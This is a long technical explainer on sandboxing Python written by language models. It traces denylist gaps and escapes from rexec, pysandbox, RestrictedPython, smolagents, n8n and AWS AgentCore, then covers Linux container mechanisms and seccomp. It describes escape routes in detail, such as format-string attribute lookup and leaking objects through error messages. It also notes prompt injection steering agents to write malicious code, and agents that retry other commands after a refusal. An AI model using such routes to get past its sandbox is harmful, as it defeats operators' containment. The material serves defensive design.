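The survey covers shell commands on one Linux system, and none of its seven operations involves the network, so its percentages do not apply directly to lists of Python modules. But with both kinds of list, many names can lead to the same effect. A shell denylist has an extra problem if the agent may run Python, because a short script can perform all seven operations.

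### Package names in Amazon's AgentCore kit

Developers also use denylists to check text that their software inserts into a command. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a Python kit for building agents on its Bedrock AgentCore service. One function in the kit installs packages in a sandbox by inserting the package names it receives into a shell command for pip, Python's package installer. The function therefore needs to ensure that each name contains nothing else that pip or the shell would act on.

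The function originally checked names against a denylist of characters. AWS's 17 June bulletin, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), reports that the list was incomplete and let through options that pip would act on. One option could make pip fetch packages from an attacker's server, and another could expose files in the sandbox. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security firm BeyondTrust found that a crafted name could also run shell commands.

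AWS replaced the denylist with a stricter validation rule in version 1.6.1, but BeyondTrust bypassed that too. A package name can end with *extras*, optional components listed in square brackets, and the new check let shell commands through in that part of the name. AWS fixed this in version 1.18.1, which it announced on 23 July in *CVE-2026-16796* (2026). The stricter rule was an improvement, but it still had to describe every part of a valid name correctly.

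For customers who could not upgrade, AWS's June bulletin recommended a fixed list of approved package names. In July, AWS advised them either not to pass untrusted or model-generated names or to check them against strict naming rules first. Where the interface allows it, a program can also avoid shell interpretation by passing each name to pip as a separate argument without a shell. The program must still reject anything that pip would read as an option.

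BeyondTrust's commands ran inside the sandbox, and the sandbox's outer isolation held. The harm the commands could do outside it depended mainly on the credentials available in the sandbox.

### Why the lists stay incomplete

The public catalogue of software weaknesses has an entry for this mistake, CWE-184, "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs", which covers protections that rely on an incomplete list of inputs to reject or make safe. For example, Promptcraft Forge Studio, a toolkit for evaluating applications of language models, removed web addresses that began with "javascript:" but not those that began with "data:", which can also carry a script. GCVE lists 451 vulnerabilities with this label, in all kinds of software. That number does not indicate how often denylists fail, because nobody counts the ones that work or the ones that no researcher has examined.

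The problem recurs partly because the platform grows after the author writes the list. A new version of Python can add functions to a previously harmless module, and installing a library can add dozens of modules at once. A denylist permits all of these until someone reviews them. Growth does not explain Fickling's omissions, which were all old modules, but it can make a complete list incomplete.

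Another reason is that the most useful tools are often the ones that can do the most harm. AWK is useful because it can process text in almost any way, including by calling other programs. Python is the extreme case, since a service that runs model-written Python cannot put Python on its denylist. A denylist can forbid only particular functions of a tool, but then whoever writes it has to understand every function, including internal ones such as those in uuid.

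Omissions from a denylist also last because they break nothing in normal use, unlike omissions from an allowlist. Fickling's PyPI page says that users whose model file is rejected by the allowlist can permit the missing import themselves, or ask Fickling's developers to review it if they are unsure whether it is safe. When pty was missing from the denylist, users saw no error that they could report. Fickling's allowlist pass could fail unnoticed for the same reason.

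A rough calculation shows how hard it is to write a complete denylist. Suppose the standard library offers 40 ways to start another program, and the denylist's author spots each one independently with probability *p*. The probability of spotting all 40 is *p*⁴⁰. Even if *p* is 0.95, the list is complete only about 13% of the time and misses two ways on average. If *p* is 0.99, the list is complete about 67% of the time. For a 95% chance of a complete list, the author could miss only about one way in 780.

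These numbers are invented, and real oversights are not independent. Someone who forgets one internal module probably forgets similar ones too. For the same average number of misses, this makes a complete list more likely than the formula suggests, but incomplete lists have more gaps, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

### What a denylist is still good for

A denylist is useful against code that doesn't try to avoid it, which includes most model-written scripts. If a model misunderstands a request and writes a script that deletes a folder, it will probably use one of the usual functions, and a short list will catch it. A denylist works less well against an agent that keeps trying after a refusal, since the agent may try another command that the list omits, even if nobody has told it to do anything harmful.

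The list also lets the service return a quick and specific error message. If the sales-file script tries to import socket, the service can reply that network access is not available and that the script should use the uploaded file, and the model can then correct the script. Without the check, the script might start, wait for a connection that a firewall has blocked, and fail a minute later with an error that does not mention the firewall.

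Denylist matches are also worth recording because they may be an early sign of prompt injection. A script that adds up sales has no reason to import ctypes directly, so if one does, the company should look at the uploaded file. Such alerts are only useful if they are rare, because people who get many false alarms soon stop investigating them. *SafePickle* (2026) observes that existing pickle scanners, which mostly look at imports, often label benign models as malicious.

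All these uses depend on treating a match as a reason to stop or investigate, but not treating the absence of a match as permission. Fickling's command-line check followed this principle in 2021. When it found nothing, it printed a warning that the file might still be unsafe and should not be loaded if it came from an untrusted source. But Fickling also has a function that checks a file and automatically loads it if the rating is "likely safe", so each module missing from the denylist became a way to run code on the machine of anyone using that function.

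For the sales-file service, the kernel or another boundary outside Python therefore has to protect the database password even when the denylist finds nothing. The company can check this by turning off the denylist in a test copy of the service and running a script that tries to read a dummy password file. If the script succeeds, the company has been relying on the denylist to protect the password.

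## Allowlists and restricted execution inside Python

An allowlist of modules closes the gaps that made Fickling's denylist fail, but it covers only imports. A script can still start from a permitted module and follow object references to almost anything in the process. To make an allowlist effective inside Python, developers must also control which attributes a script can access and which operations it can perform. People have been trying to do this since the 1990s, and it has been harder than choosing which modules to allow.

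### rexec and Bastion

Python once included a system of this kind. As Python's *Restricted Execution* explains, a trusted program called the supervisor created a "padded cell" and ran untrusted code inside it. The `rexec` module built the cell, and `Bastion` wrapped objects to limit how code in the cell could access them. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used these modules to run applets, small programs that arrive with a web page.

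The interpreter helped enforce the restrictions. Python code finds its built-in functions through an object called `__builtins__`. If the supervisor had replaced the standard object with its own, the interpreter treated the code as restricted rather than trusted and withheld a few attributes, including the one that gives access to the global names of a function's module.

By default, Python's *rexec* permitted 18 built-in modules, 15 names from the os module and seven from sys. For built-in functions it used a denylist of three names, on the grounds that most built-ins were harmless. The permitted modules included marshal, which Trail of Bits later had to add to Fickling's denylist. The default replacement for `open` blocked writing to files but allowed reading any file, so a script in the sales-file service could have read a password file. A wrong entry on an allowlist is as hard to notice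 as a missing entry on a denylist, because neither breaks a legitimate script.

Python 2.2 made restricted execution untenable by merging built-in types and programmer-defined classes into one system, known as new-style classes, which gave programs new ways to examine objects. In a discussion with Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, titled *new features for 2.3?*, Python's developers traced most of rexec's vulnerabilities to these additions, which restricted mode did not block. Van Rossum wanted to keep restricted mode even if it was imperfect, but nobody had time to repair it. In January 2003 he made Bastion raise an error whenever a program tried to use it, and he cited the new classes as the reason in his log message, *python/dist/src/Lib Bastion.py,1.6,1.7* (gvanrossum, 2003). Python 2.3 disabled both rexec and Bastion, and Python 3 removed rexec.

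Van Rossum (2009) recalled in *Challenge* that Samuele Pedroni had attacked rexec by making the supervisor call one of its own functions with arguments supplied by the restricted code. This attack did not depend on a forgotten attribute in the way other attacks did. The supervisor was not restricted, so the call ran with full privileges. Any in-process sandbox has this problem if trusted code handles objects that the script can influence.

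Coghlan (2014), in *Reviving restricted mode?*, summarized the reasoning behind the removal: sandboxing is hard enough for operating systems to do, and harder still inside a process. He added that a sandbox that denies everything is fairly easy to build but fairly useless. The difficulty is in permitting only some activities, because code can often use a little access to gain more than anyone intended.

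### From Tav's challenge to pysandbox

In February 2009 van Rossum (2009) told Python's developers that a programmer called Tav wanted to revive restricted mode. Tav planned to let users run code within his application on App Engine, Google's hosting service. App Engine's sandbox already blocked forbidden system calls, so he needed only an extra barrier between his application and his users' code.

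Tav blamed rexec's failure on its use of classes and proposed using functions instead. A Python function can hold private variables that were defined where the function was created. For example, a function that reads a file can hold the open file object in such a variable. A script given only that function can read the file's contents but cannot reach the file object, provided that it cannot look inside the function. Restricted mode, parts of which were still in the interpreter, blocked most ways of looking inside. Tav believed that only two more attributes had to be blocked in Python 2.5, and a third in 2.6, and wrote a six-line patch to block them.

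Benjamin Peterson, another developer, asked whether anyone wanted to maintain such a patch as the language changed, since new features would surely bring new ways around it. Tav offered to maintain it.

He then invited people to break a demonstration called `safelite.py`. Contestants received a function for reading files and had to find a way to write a file (rules quoted in van Rossum, 2009, *Challenge*). Victor Stinner succeeded that same evening. Tav responded by removing `reload`, a built-in function that loads a module again. He acknowledged that a few hours later a contestant called Farshid noticed that the sandbox passed the real file object to `isinstance`, the built-in function for checking an object's type (Tav, 2009, *Challenge*). By replacing that function with his own version, Farshid could make the sandbox's trusted code give him the file. Pedroni's attack on rexec had also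 relied on trusted code.

Stinner still thought Tav's approach was promising. He added more protections and released pysandbox 1.0 in June 2010. Coghlan later recalled that Stinner had started the project partly to prove the sceptics wrong.

pysandbox ran untrusted code in an empty namespace, meaning that the code started with no names except those the sandbox gave it. Stinner (2011), in *Python jails*, describes an allowlist for built-in functions and another for imports, which covered both the modules and the names within them. Objects from outside came in as *proxies*, stand-ins that allowed the script to read the originals but not change them. For attributes, however, pysandbox used a denylist. It had to hide each attribute that led to trouble, and the people attacking it only had to find another.

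The first serious flaw appeared three months after the release. A script could alter the dictionary that held the built-in functions, including the sandbox's own replacements. Stinner wanted to use a protected type for this dictionary, but CPython's core code read it directly and worked only with an ordinary one. He had to block common operations, such as deleting an item, on all dictionaries instead. He later blocked another dictionary method that could do the same damage.

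Seven months later he removed the time limit, because it could not interrupt a long calculation inside a C function. He also blocked an attribute that could crash the interpreter, but had to unblock it on Python 2.5 because of a different bug. Pysandbox had accumulated many such patches by the time the 2013 security challenge produced two more escapes in less than a day.

Stinner called the project broken by design partly because he had to trust so much code. A security boundary needs to be small enough for reviewers to check, but his was the whole Python core, which had 126,000 lines of C.

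He also concluded that nobody could use pysandbox for anything much harder than evaluating 1+(2*3). Users could not turn off individual protections, since the sandbox needed them all. Pysandbox could not make proxies for arbitrary objects, so the sales-file service could not have passed a pandas table into it. It also could not restrict modules written in C, so it could not have controlled what pandas did.

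Near the end of the project, Stinner began moving the untrusted code into a separate process. This made it easier to enforce limits on time and memory, and a crash no longer brought down the whole application. But every object passed between the processes had to be converted to bytes, which made it even harder to give the script anything useful. In his archived *pysandbox* repository, he advises running Python inside a sandbox rather than putting a sandbox inside Python.

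### The case for continuing

In *Challenge*, Ribbens (2016) asked Python's developers to break a new sandbox that relied mainly on inspecting the syntax tree before the code ran. The sandbox rejected any name or attribute that began with an underscore, as well as a few others known to be dangerous. It also removed ten built-in functions and banned the `with` statement.

At first the sandbox permitted no imports. Ribbens pointed out that an import can be dangerous even if the module is harmless, because the untrusted code may alter a module that the surrounding application also uses. A script that changed the shared datetime class, for instance, could give the application the wrong date. He planned to copy selected parts of approved modules instead, once he was confident in the rest of the design.

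The first escape came about an hour after his message. It used `exec`, which was still available and supplies a fresh set of built-ins when the caller passes a namespace without one. Ribbens stopped scripts from passing namespaces to `exec`. Half an hour later, Marcin Kościelnicki escaped through the frame of a coroutine, a kind of function that can pause and resume. The attribute that exposes this frame was new in Python 3.5, which Ribbens had never used, and he added it to his list of forbidden names.

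Stinner (2016), in *Challenge*, told Ribbens not to waste his time. Ribbens replied that none of the known programs for crashing Python worked in his sandbox, except one that only ran for a long time. Serhiy Storchaka then crashed the interpreter with a few lines that used only ordinary built-in functions.

Steven D'Aprano made the most careful argument for continuing. Stinner had counted 20,156 lines of C behind Python's string type alone and asked whether Ribbens had reviewed them all. D'Aprano replied in *Challenge* (2016) that Ribbens did not need to. Strings had 44 methods without leading underscores, and a script could use only what those methods returned. If a method can only return true or false, a script cannot get a module from it, whatever its C code does. Ribbens could therefore check the 44 methods and block any that exposed something dangerous.

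This would greatly reduce the work, but it leaves two gaps. D'Aprano conceded that a memory error inside a method could let an attacker run code, regardless of what the method was supposed to return. The second gap is `format`, the method that fills in text templates. It would pass the audit because it returns only a string, but Stinner had discovered in a few minutes that it could look up forbidden attributes while building that string.

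D'Aprano also thought it unfair to demand perfection of Ribbens when Apple and the Linux developers had to fix security holes too. In *Challenge*, Fijalkowski (2016) answered a similar complaint from Ribbens. People had broken the sandbox almost at once, Ribbens had patched it, and they had broken it again. Fijalkowski argued that repeating this would not make it secure, because real attackers would spend more than five minutes on it and would not report what they found. A flaw every few years may be tolerable if somebody fixes it quickly, but a flaw found within the hour suggests that many more remain.

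Ribbens did not entirely trust operating-system sandboxes either, but he said he might trust a restricted Python running inside one. This is a more modest use of restricted Python than relying on it alone.

### RestrictedPython

According to van Rossum's thread, Tav said he didn't use the existing package RestrictedPython because of performance and a preference for simplicity. RestrictedPython comes from Zope, a web application server that lets people write short scripts through the browser. It is older than pysandbox and has lasted much longer.

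The package changes the script before Python compiles it. Suppose the sales-file script contains the expression `orders.total`.

1. RestrictedPython parses the script into a syntax tree and visits every part. It rejects any kind of syntax for which it has no rule, so a feature added to a new version of Python stays forbidden until a maintainer writes one. It also rejects names and attributes that begin with an underscore.
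2. It rewrites the sensitive operations that remain. `orders.total` becomes a call to a function named `_getattr_`, with the object `orders` and the text "total" as arguments. Looking up an item, looping over a collection and assigning to an attribute get similar treatment.
3. Python compiles the rewritten tree into ordinary bytecode.
4. The application runs the bytecode with a set of global names that it has chosen. These include the permitted built-ins and the application's own version of `_getattr_`, which decides whether this script may read this attribute of this object.

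If the application supplies no `_getattr_`, the expression fails. If it supplies Python's normal `getattr`, the script can read every attribute that passed the first step. The application is therefore entirely responsible for the policy. Likewise, a script can import modules only if the application provides an import function.

Rewriting the script so that a check receives the actual object and attribute at run time is much better than using a list of forbidden names. However, the check only applies to operations in the script's own text. When `orders.total` runs code inside pandas, that code has not been rewritten and can open files as usual. Four advisories between 2023 and January 2025 concern other ways around the check that the rewriting did not cover.

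| Advisory | What the guards missed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-37271 | Generators, functions that produce values one at a time, gave access to frames and so to code outside the restricted environment | 5.3 and 6.1 |
| CVE-2023-41039 | `format` and related functions looked up attributes without calling `_getattr_` | 5.4 and 6.2 |
| CVE-2024-47532 | An error object exposed a protected value, with help from the string module | 7.3 |
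| CVE-2025-22153 | A bug in CPython's handling of `except*`, a newer way to catch errors, let a script bypass the restrictions | 8.0 |

The last fix removed support for `except*`. As designed, RestrictedPython had rejected it until a maintainer wrote a rule for it. The maintainer could not have accounted for a CPython bug that nobody knew about.

RestrictedPython's maintainers present it as a tool that lets an application define an environment for untrusted code, not as a sandbox. In Zope, the guard can check the permissions already attached to each object, and the people who write scripts normally have accounts on the site. This use is reasonable because the scripts are short, the objects belong to the application, and an administrator can find out who wrote each script. The sales-file service has none of these advantages, and it would need a policy for hundreds of pandas functions, several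 of which read files or fetch web addresses.

### smolagents and its local executor

smolagents is Hugging Face's library for building agents that act by writing Python. Its `LocalPythonExecutor` goes a step further than RestrictedPython, because it does not hand the script to CPython as a compiled program. Hugging Face explains that the executor loads the syntax tree and carries it out operation by operation. To evaluate `orders.total`, it finds `orders`, checks the attribute and then looks it up. It is in effect a small Python interpreter written in Python.

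According to an early version of Hugging Face's documentation, *Secure code execution*, the executor permits only the imports that the user has listed, performs only operations that its developers have defined, and stops after a maximum number of operations. The company reported that it had never seen the executor damage anyone's environment, but called it "not watertight". For example, a model allowed to use an image library could fill the disk by saving thousands of pictures.

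Defining each operation prevents some of the surprises that occurred with pysandbox, since new syntax does nothing until someone implements it. But the executor uses ordinary Python objects, and CPython runs any permitted library function it calls in the usual way. An attacker can therefore escape the small interpreter through any permitted function or attribute that gives access to something outside it.

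NVD's *CVE-2025-5120* describes an escape of this kind in version 1.14.0. Attackers could use allowlisted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host, despite checks before and during execution. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) reports that the executor also did not check every attribute whose name begins and ends with two underscores. To exploit this, an attacker had to use prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. Version 1.21.0 fixed this flaw.

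Hugging Face had also added a check on values. According to its post about the change, the executor inspects what each operation returns, accepting simple types such as numbers and lists and blocking dangerous functions and modules. This addresses the right problem, because a dangerous object is just as dangerous when a script reaches it under another name. Hugging Face also warns there that local execution is never completely safe.

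A later report, in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package*, concerns version 1.24.0. An attacker could use the request-sending functions in `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, to make the server running the agent contact addresses of the attacker's choice. GitLab records that the vendor did not respond. It is debatable whether this is a flaw in the executor, because the executor does not permit `requests` by default. Someone who adds it has permitted network access, and an allowlist of module names cannot specify which addresses are acceptable.

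NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents* recommends against adding such imports. The generated Python should handle logic, arithmetic and text, and call developer-written tools for everything else. A tool for reading orders from a database can check its arguments and return only the current customer's orders, whereas a general database library leaves both to the script.

Hugging Face has gradually weakened its security claims for the local Python executor. Its documentation called the executor "designed for security", and a later version described it as a first layer of security. The current edition, *Python code executors*, covers version 1.26.0 and says the executor "is not a security sandbox". The executor still restricts imports and built-ins, stops after 30 seconds by default, keeps variables between steps and captures printed output. These features help developers test agents. For untrusted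 code, Hugging Face tells users to choose a remote executor, which runs the script in a container or another isolated environment.

Running the script elsewhere creates a new trust boundary where its results are returned. GitLab lists a 2025 vulnerability in the remote executor, caused by unsafe handling of the data it received. If a program loads a pickle from a sandbox, code in the sandbox may be able to execute code outside it. The current version uses JSON, a plain data format, by default and keeps pickle as an optional "legacy mode" with a warning.

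### n8n with no imports allowed

n8n is a platform for automating business processes, and many of its users connect language models to other services with it. A workflow can contain a step written in Python. For these steps n8n introduced a native Python runner, after an earlier sandbox based on Pyodide (Python compiled to WebAssembly).

*Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape* (Nehorai, 2026) reports that the native runner's import allowlist was empty by default, so scripts could not import any modules, from the standard library or elsewhere. n8n also removed 22 built-in functions, including `open` and `getattr`, and checked the syntax tree for dangerous attributes before running the code.

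Nehorai's team at the security firm JFrog escaped anyway, by combining text formatting with error handling. Formatting could reach attributes that the syntax check would have rejected, but it produced only text, which a script cannot call. Since Python 3.10, though, the error for a missing attribute also contains the object on which the lookup failed. A script could make formatting fail at the right point, catch the error and take the object from it. D'Aprano's audit of return values would not have caught this, because the script gets the object from the error, not from the value that `format` returns.

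RestrictedPython's maintainers published their advisory about the same feature of error objects in September 2024, more than a year before JFrog disclosed the n8n flaw (CVE-2026-0863). The feature was also older than n8n's native runner, whose check did not cover it. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2.

How much an attacker gained depended on where the runner was. In "internal" mode, n8n ran the Python code as a subprocess on its main server. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) states that any logged-in user with basic permissions could take over the whole n8n installation in this mode, presumably including the credentials it used to reach other services. In "external" mode, the code ran in a *sidecar*, a separate container beside the main n8n container. The attacker controlled the sidecar and could see any data the workflow sent there, but needed another vulnerability to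 go further.

The escape and the allowlist were the same in both cases. The difference came from the container, which is independent of Python. In internal mode, running the code in a separate process helped little because that process ran on the main server without a strong boundary around it.

### PyPy's sandbox

The discussion *Extending subinterpreters with sandboxing capabilities* began with a proposal to sandbox code using subinterpreters, which are additional interpreters within one process. One contributor objected that each subinterpreter has the full power of CPython, Python's standard interpreter, and is just as hard to confine. The contributor explained that sandboxing the Python language is feasible, but sandboxing CPython from the inside is not, because of how it is built and how thoroughly it lets programs examine themselves.

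PyPy, another implementation of Python, has a sandbox built on a different principle. A script may use any attribute and explore the whole object graph, but the interpreter that runs it cannot contact the operating system directly. According to PyPy, its developers generate a special version of the interpreter that replaces every call to an outside function. When a script tries to open the sales file, the interpreter writes the operation's name and arguments to a pipe, a channel to another process, and waits for an answer.

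The process at the other end, called the controller, is an ordinary trusted program. It may refuse the request, carry it out or make up a result. For example, it can show the script an imaginary folder that contains only the sales file. If the script then tries to open the password file, the request fails because no such file exists there. The controller also makes up the number that identifies the open file in the script, so the script never holds a real file.

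This design makes hidden references in the object graph much less dangerous, because a script that finds one to the os module can use its functions only to send requests to the controller. The design still depends on the script being unable to corrupt the interpreter's memory and make its own system calls. PyPy's developers consider such an attack unlikely but possible in theory, because a program generates the interpreter's C code and adds checks against reading or writing outside an array.

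The controller's policy also has to be correct, and Stinner, to whom Coghlan was replying, had heard that it was very hard to write. PyPy's sandbox sends every request to the controller by default, which is safe, but someone must then decide which requests a useful program needs.

PyPy's documentation now describes this version as old and unmaintained, with a replacement in development on separate branches. Its developers tested the old version with Python 2, and most built-in modules are unavailable in it. The sales-file script would not run there because NumPy and pandas contain compiled code that does not go through the replaced functions.

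App Engine offered a more practical version of the same division for ordinary CPython. When Stinner tried it in 2011, he found that it put the boundary between the Python process and the Linux kernel, so the restrictions also covered modules written in C. App Engine could therefore allow almost every module, though it still excluded ctypes. Google had also changed Python's standard library so that a script that tried to write a file got a clear Python error instead of an obscure one from the operating system. Security did not depend on these changes, because the boundary outside Python enforced the restrictions.

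## The Linux mechanisms behind a container

App Engine put its security boundary between the Python process and the kernel. A container puts it in the same place, using features of any current Linux kernel. A program called a *container runtime* starts a process and applies several separate restrictions to it before the untrusted code runs, since Linux has no single container feature. The restrictions appear below in roughly the order a runtime applies them. The runtime needs its own privileges to set up the first ones, so it gives those privileges up near the end.

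### Namespaces

A *namespace* gives a group of processes its own version of something that the whole server would otherwise share.

In a process namespace, the only processes visible to the sales-file script are itself and any it starts, numbered from 1. Linux normally lets a process read the environment variables of other processes under the same account, through a folder called `/proc`. If the reporting service keeps the database password in an environment variable, the script could read it there. A new process namespace with a fresh `/proc` hides the reporting service from the script. The runtime must also start the script without the password variable, or the script inherits it.

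A mount namespace gives the script its own set of mounted filesystems. That set starts as a copy of the host's, so the namespace protects nothing until the runtime changes the mounts.

A network namespace begins with only a loopback interface, which connects the container to itself. With only that interface, the script cannot reach the company's database or send a customer's orders to a stranger's server. Docker normally adds a virtual network card that connects the container to outside networks, so the service has to request a container without one. Many agents need some network access, and controlling it is a separate problem. A network namespace also does not isolate a *Unix socket* that has a file path. Programs on the same machine use such sockets to communicate, and if the runtime shares the socket's file with the container, the script can use it too.

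A user namespace can make the script appear to run as root, the Linux administrator, while the host treats it as an account with no special rights. If the script escapes the container, it has only an ordinary user's rights on the host. Docker leaves user namespaces off by default, so root inside a Docker container is also root to the kernel, and only the other restrictions limit what it can do. The service can avoid much of this risk by running the script under an ordinary account.

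Some kernel resources have no namespace, so the runtime has to protect them by other means. Docker's documentation gives two examples, the system date and the kernel's keyring, where programs store cryptographic keys.

### A separate root filesystem

The runtime next makes the container image the root folder of the new mount namespace and detaches the old root. This gives the script a small Linux system with Python, pandas and their libraries. The runtime also adds the sales file, which is read-only, and an empty folder for the summary.

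The other customers' files and the service's code have no path inside the container, so the script can't open them. For this company, that is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement, but it depends on which files the runtime shares with the container. If a developer shares the entire upload folder because that is easier than picking out one file, the script can read every customer's data. Making the rest of the filesystem read-only is also worthwhile because it stops one script from altering pandas for the next script in the same container.

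### Control groups

*Control groups*, or cgroups, limit how much of the server a group of processes can use. They do not hide any part of the machine from the script.

If a control group reaches its memory limit and the kernel cannot free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group. A group with a processor limit of 50 milliseconds in every 100 gets half of one processor's time. This slows an endless loop but does not stop it. A limit on the number of processes stops a script that starts copies of itself. Docker sets no memory or processor limit by default.

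The process limit also counts threads (separate lines of execution within one process). The mathematical library behind NumPy usually starts one thread for each processor it detects, so on a server with 64 processors, a limit of 32 may make `import pandas` fail in a way that looks like a broken installation.

The older `setrlimit` system call limits the resources a process can use. healeycodes used it in a small Python sandbox to cap processor time, memory and the size of files the script could write. The memory limit applies to each process separately, so a script limited to 512 megabytes can use 20 gigabytes by starting 40 processes. A cgroup limits their combined memory. With either mechanism, the service also needs a wall-clock timeout, because a sleeping script uses no processor time but still occupies a place on the server. Cgroups can limit the rate of disk reads and writes but not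 the space a script fills, so the output folder needs a size limit.

### Linux capabilities and no-new-privileges

Linux divides the administrator's power into about 40 *Linux capabilities*, which are unrelated to object capabilities. One lets a process ignore file permissions, and another lets it set the clock. The broadest, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers mounting disks and much else. Docker removes all but 14 from a container. A script that adds up orders needs none of them, so the service can drop them all. The kernel then refuses to let the script mount the host's disk or read another user's private file, even if the script runs as root.

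Dropping privileges achieves little if the script can get them back. Some Linux programs, such as sudo, run with their owner's rights no matter who starts them. The *no-new-privileges* flag turns this off for a process and all its descendants, and no process can clear it once set. The script can still start sudo, but sudo gains no extra rights. Docker leaves this flag off by default as well.

### Seccomp

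The last restriction, *seccomp*, limits which system calls a process may make. Its original form allowed only four: reading and writing files that were already open, returning from a signal handler, and exiting. Python cannot start with only those calls. Runtimes now use filters instead.

A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs each time a process makes a system call, before acting on it. The filter receives the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments. It can compare these values with constants and jump forward, but it cannot loop, so it always finishes. It returns an action, mainly to allow the call, to skip it and give the process an error, or to kill the process. A process can add more filters later, and the kernel applies the strictest result. No process can remove a filter, and child processes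 inherit them all.

A filter has to check the architecture because system call numbers vary between architectures. Call number 11 releases memory on a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, but starts another program in the same machine's 32-bit mode. A filter that checked only the number would have to allow both calls or block both.

The runtime installs the filter last because the filter would otherwise block the runtime's own work, such as mounting folders. An ordinary process must set the no-new-privileges flag before it can install a filter. Without this rule, the process could start a program like sudo under a filter that made the program's safety steps fail.

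### Docker's default profile

Docker applies a seccomp filter by default. According to Docker's documentation, this profile disables around 44 of more than 300 system calls and is "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility". The figure of 44 is approximate, since Docker's own list of notable blocked calls has 55 entries, some of which the profile blocks only for certain arguments. The profile is an allowlist, so any call it does not list fails, including calls that Linux adds in future. The error is normally "permission denied", but for calls newer than any the profile lists, Docker's default runtime, runc, returns the error for a call that does not exist.

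Many of the blocked calls let a program change the kernel or the whole machine, for example by loading kernel modules, mounting disks, setting the clock or rebooting. Most of these also require a Linux capability that the container lacks, so they would fail even without the filter. The filter matters more for calls that need no such capability. An ordinary process can create a user namespace and act as root inside it, which opens up parts of the kernel that are normally out of reach. Docker's filter prevents this and also blocks the three calls of io_uring, a fast way to read and write data, because of vulnerabilities that attackers could use to break out of a container.

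Docker's profile does little to protect the company's data directly. A script running under it can still open files, start programs and make network connections, because nearly all software needs to. The profile mainly reduces the amount of kernel code that an attacker can reach. The namespaces and shared folders determine which files and networks the script can access.

A container may also have no filter. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many servers, starts them without a seccomp profile by default, but an administrator can make the runtime's own profile the default for all of them.

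### A tighter list for the pandas script

Docker recommends leaving its profile unchanged, which is sensible advice for people who would otherwise loosen it to make a program work. The sales-file service runs only one kind of program, so its profile could be much stricter. The table shows the main groups of calls that a pandas script needs.

| Calls | Why the script needs them | How far a filter can narrow them |
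|---|---|---|
| `read`, `write`, `lseek`, `close` | Reading orders, writing the summary and messages | To particular open files, if their numbers are known in advance |
| `openat`, `newfstatat`, `getdents64` | Opening files and listing folders, which Python also does for imports | To reading only, but not to particular paths |
| `mmap`, `mprotect`, `munmap`, `brk` | Memory for tables, and loading compiled libraries | To memory that cannot hold executable code, after the last library has loaded |
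| `clone`, `futex` | NumPy's threads | To new threads in the same process, so no new processes |
| `getrandom`, signal and clock calls | Python's own start-up and housekeeping | Rarely worth narrowing |
| `execve` | Starting Python itself | Not to Python alone, because the program's path is not visible |

The list can leave out calls for network sockets, changing permissions and inspecting other processes. If the script writes only its summary and the service cleans up afterwards, the list can also leave out calls for deleting and renaming files.

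`execve`, the call that starts a new program, is hard to block because it is needed once to start Python. If the runtime installs the filter before starting Python, the filter must allow `execve`, and the script can then use it too. healeycodes' sandbox avoids this by having a trusted Python process restrict itself just before it runs the untrusted code. The service could combine the two approaches. The runtime would install a moderate filter, and a small launcher would import pandas, add a stricter filter that refuses `execve`, and run the script.

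The filter installed in this second step normally covers only the thread that installs it, and by then NumPy has started several others. A script with ctypes can alter the memory those threads use and make them issue the forbidden calls. The launcher must therefore have the kernel apply the filter to every thread at once.

Working out which calls belong on the list is also slow. A developer can run typical scripts and record the calls they make, but the record covers only those runs. Pandas loads some libraries only when a script first needs them, so a spreadsheet in an unusual format may trigger a call that no test made. The script may then crash or hang, with no mention of seccomp in the error.

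Upgrades can also break the list. Newer versions of the C library create threads with `clone3` instead of `clone`. Berrangé (2021) explains in *seccomp*, the note to a change in Docker's profile, that `clone3` keeps its options in a block of memory that a filter cannot read, so Docker could not carry over its rules about new namespaces. The profile instead returns the error for a call that does not exist, which makes the C library fall back to `clone`, whose options the filter can check. If the profile returned "Permission denied", the library would fail to create the thread.

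A filter can refuse a system call or kill the process that makes it. healeycodes' filter refuses with the error "operation not permitted", so users can tell that the sandbox stopped them. Killing the process is safer and leaves a clearer trace in the logs when the call is one that no pandas script has reason to make, such as inspecting another process's memory.

### Why this is sounder than an import check

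An import check has to cover every module and function that leads to a dangerous operation. The seccomp filter checks the system calls that carry out the operation. A script can open a file with the built-in `open`, a function it found in the object graph, pandas or ctypes, but in each case the process has to make a system call. The many file-reading commands that Chen and Lin found missing from denylists all open the file with one of a few system calls.

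The kernel also stores the filter outside the program's memory, so a script cannot use ctypes to overwrite it, as it could with an import function or an audit hook. An attacker who fully controls the Python process still has to find a flaw in the kernel or a harmful use for a system call that the filter allows.

Seccomp filters only system calls, a process's requests to the kernel. It cannot stop a script from changing the list of test results in its own process, as the HumanEval harness would have allowed, because that change needs no system call.

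### What a filter cannot check

Many system calls receive a *pointer*, the memory address where the data is stored. When the script opens the sales file, the filter receives the number of the call, the address of the path and a value that shows whether the file is being opened for reading or writing. It cannot follow the address to read the path, so it cannot distinguish the sales file from a password file. Following the address would be unsafe anyway, because another thread could change the path after the check but before the kernel used it. A server's network address is also passed by pointer, so a filter can forbid network connections but cannot permit them to only one server.

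On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail), a flaw in the Linux code that lets programs use the kernel's cryptographic functions through AF_ALG sockets. Docker (2026) explains that any program able to open such a socket could alter the kernel's cached copy of files it was only allowed to read. Containers on one host share that cache, so the damage could spread to other containers and to the host. Docker's default profile allowed these sockets, and many Linux distributions had no corrected kernel ready.

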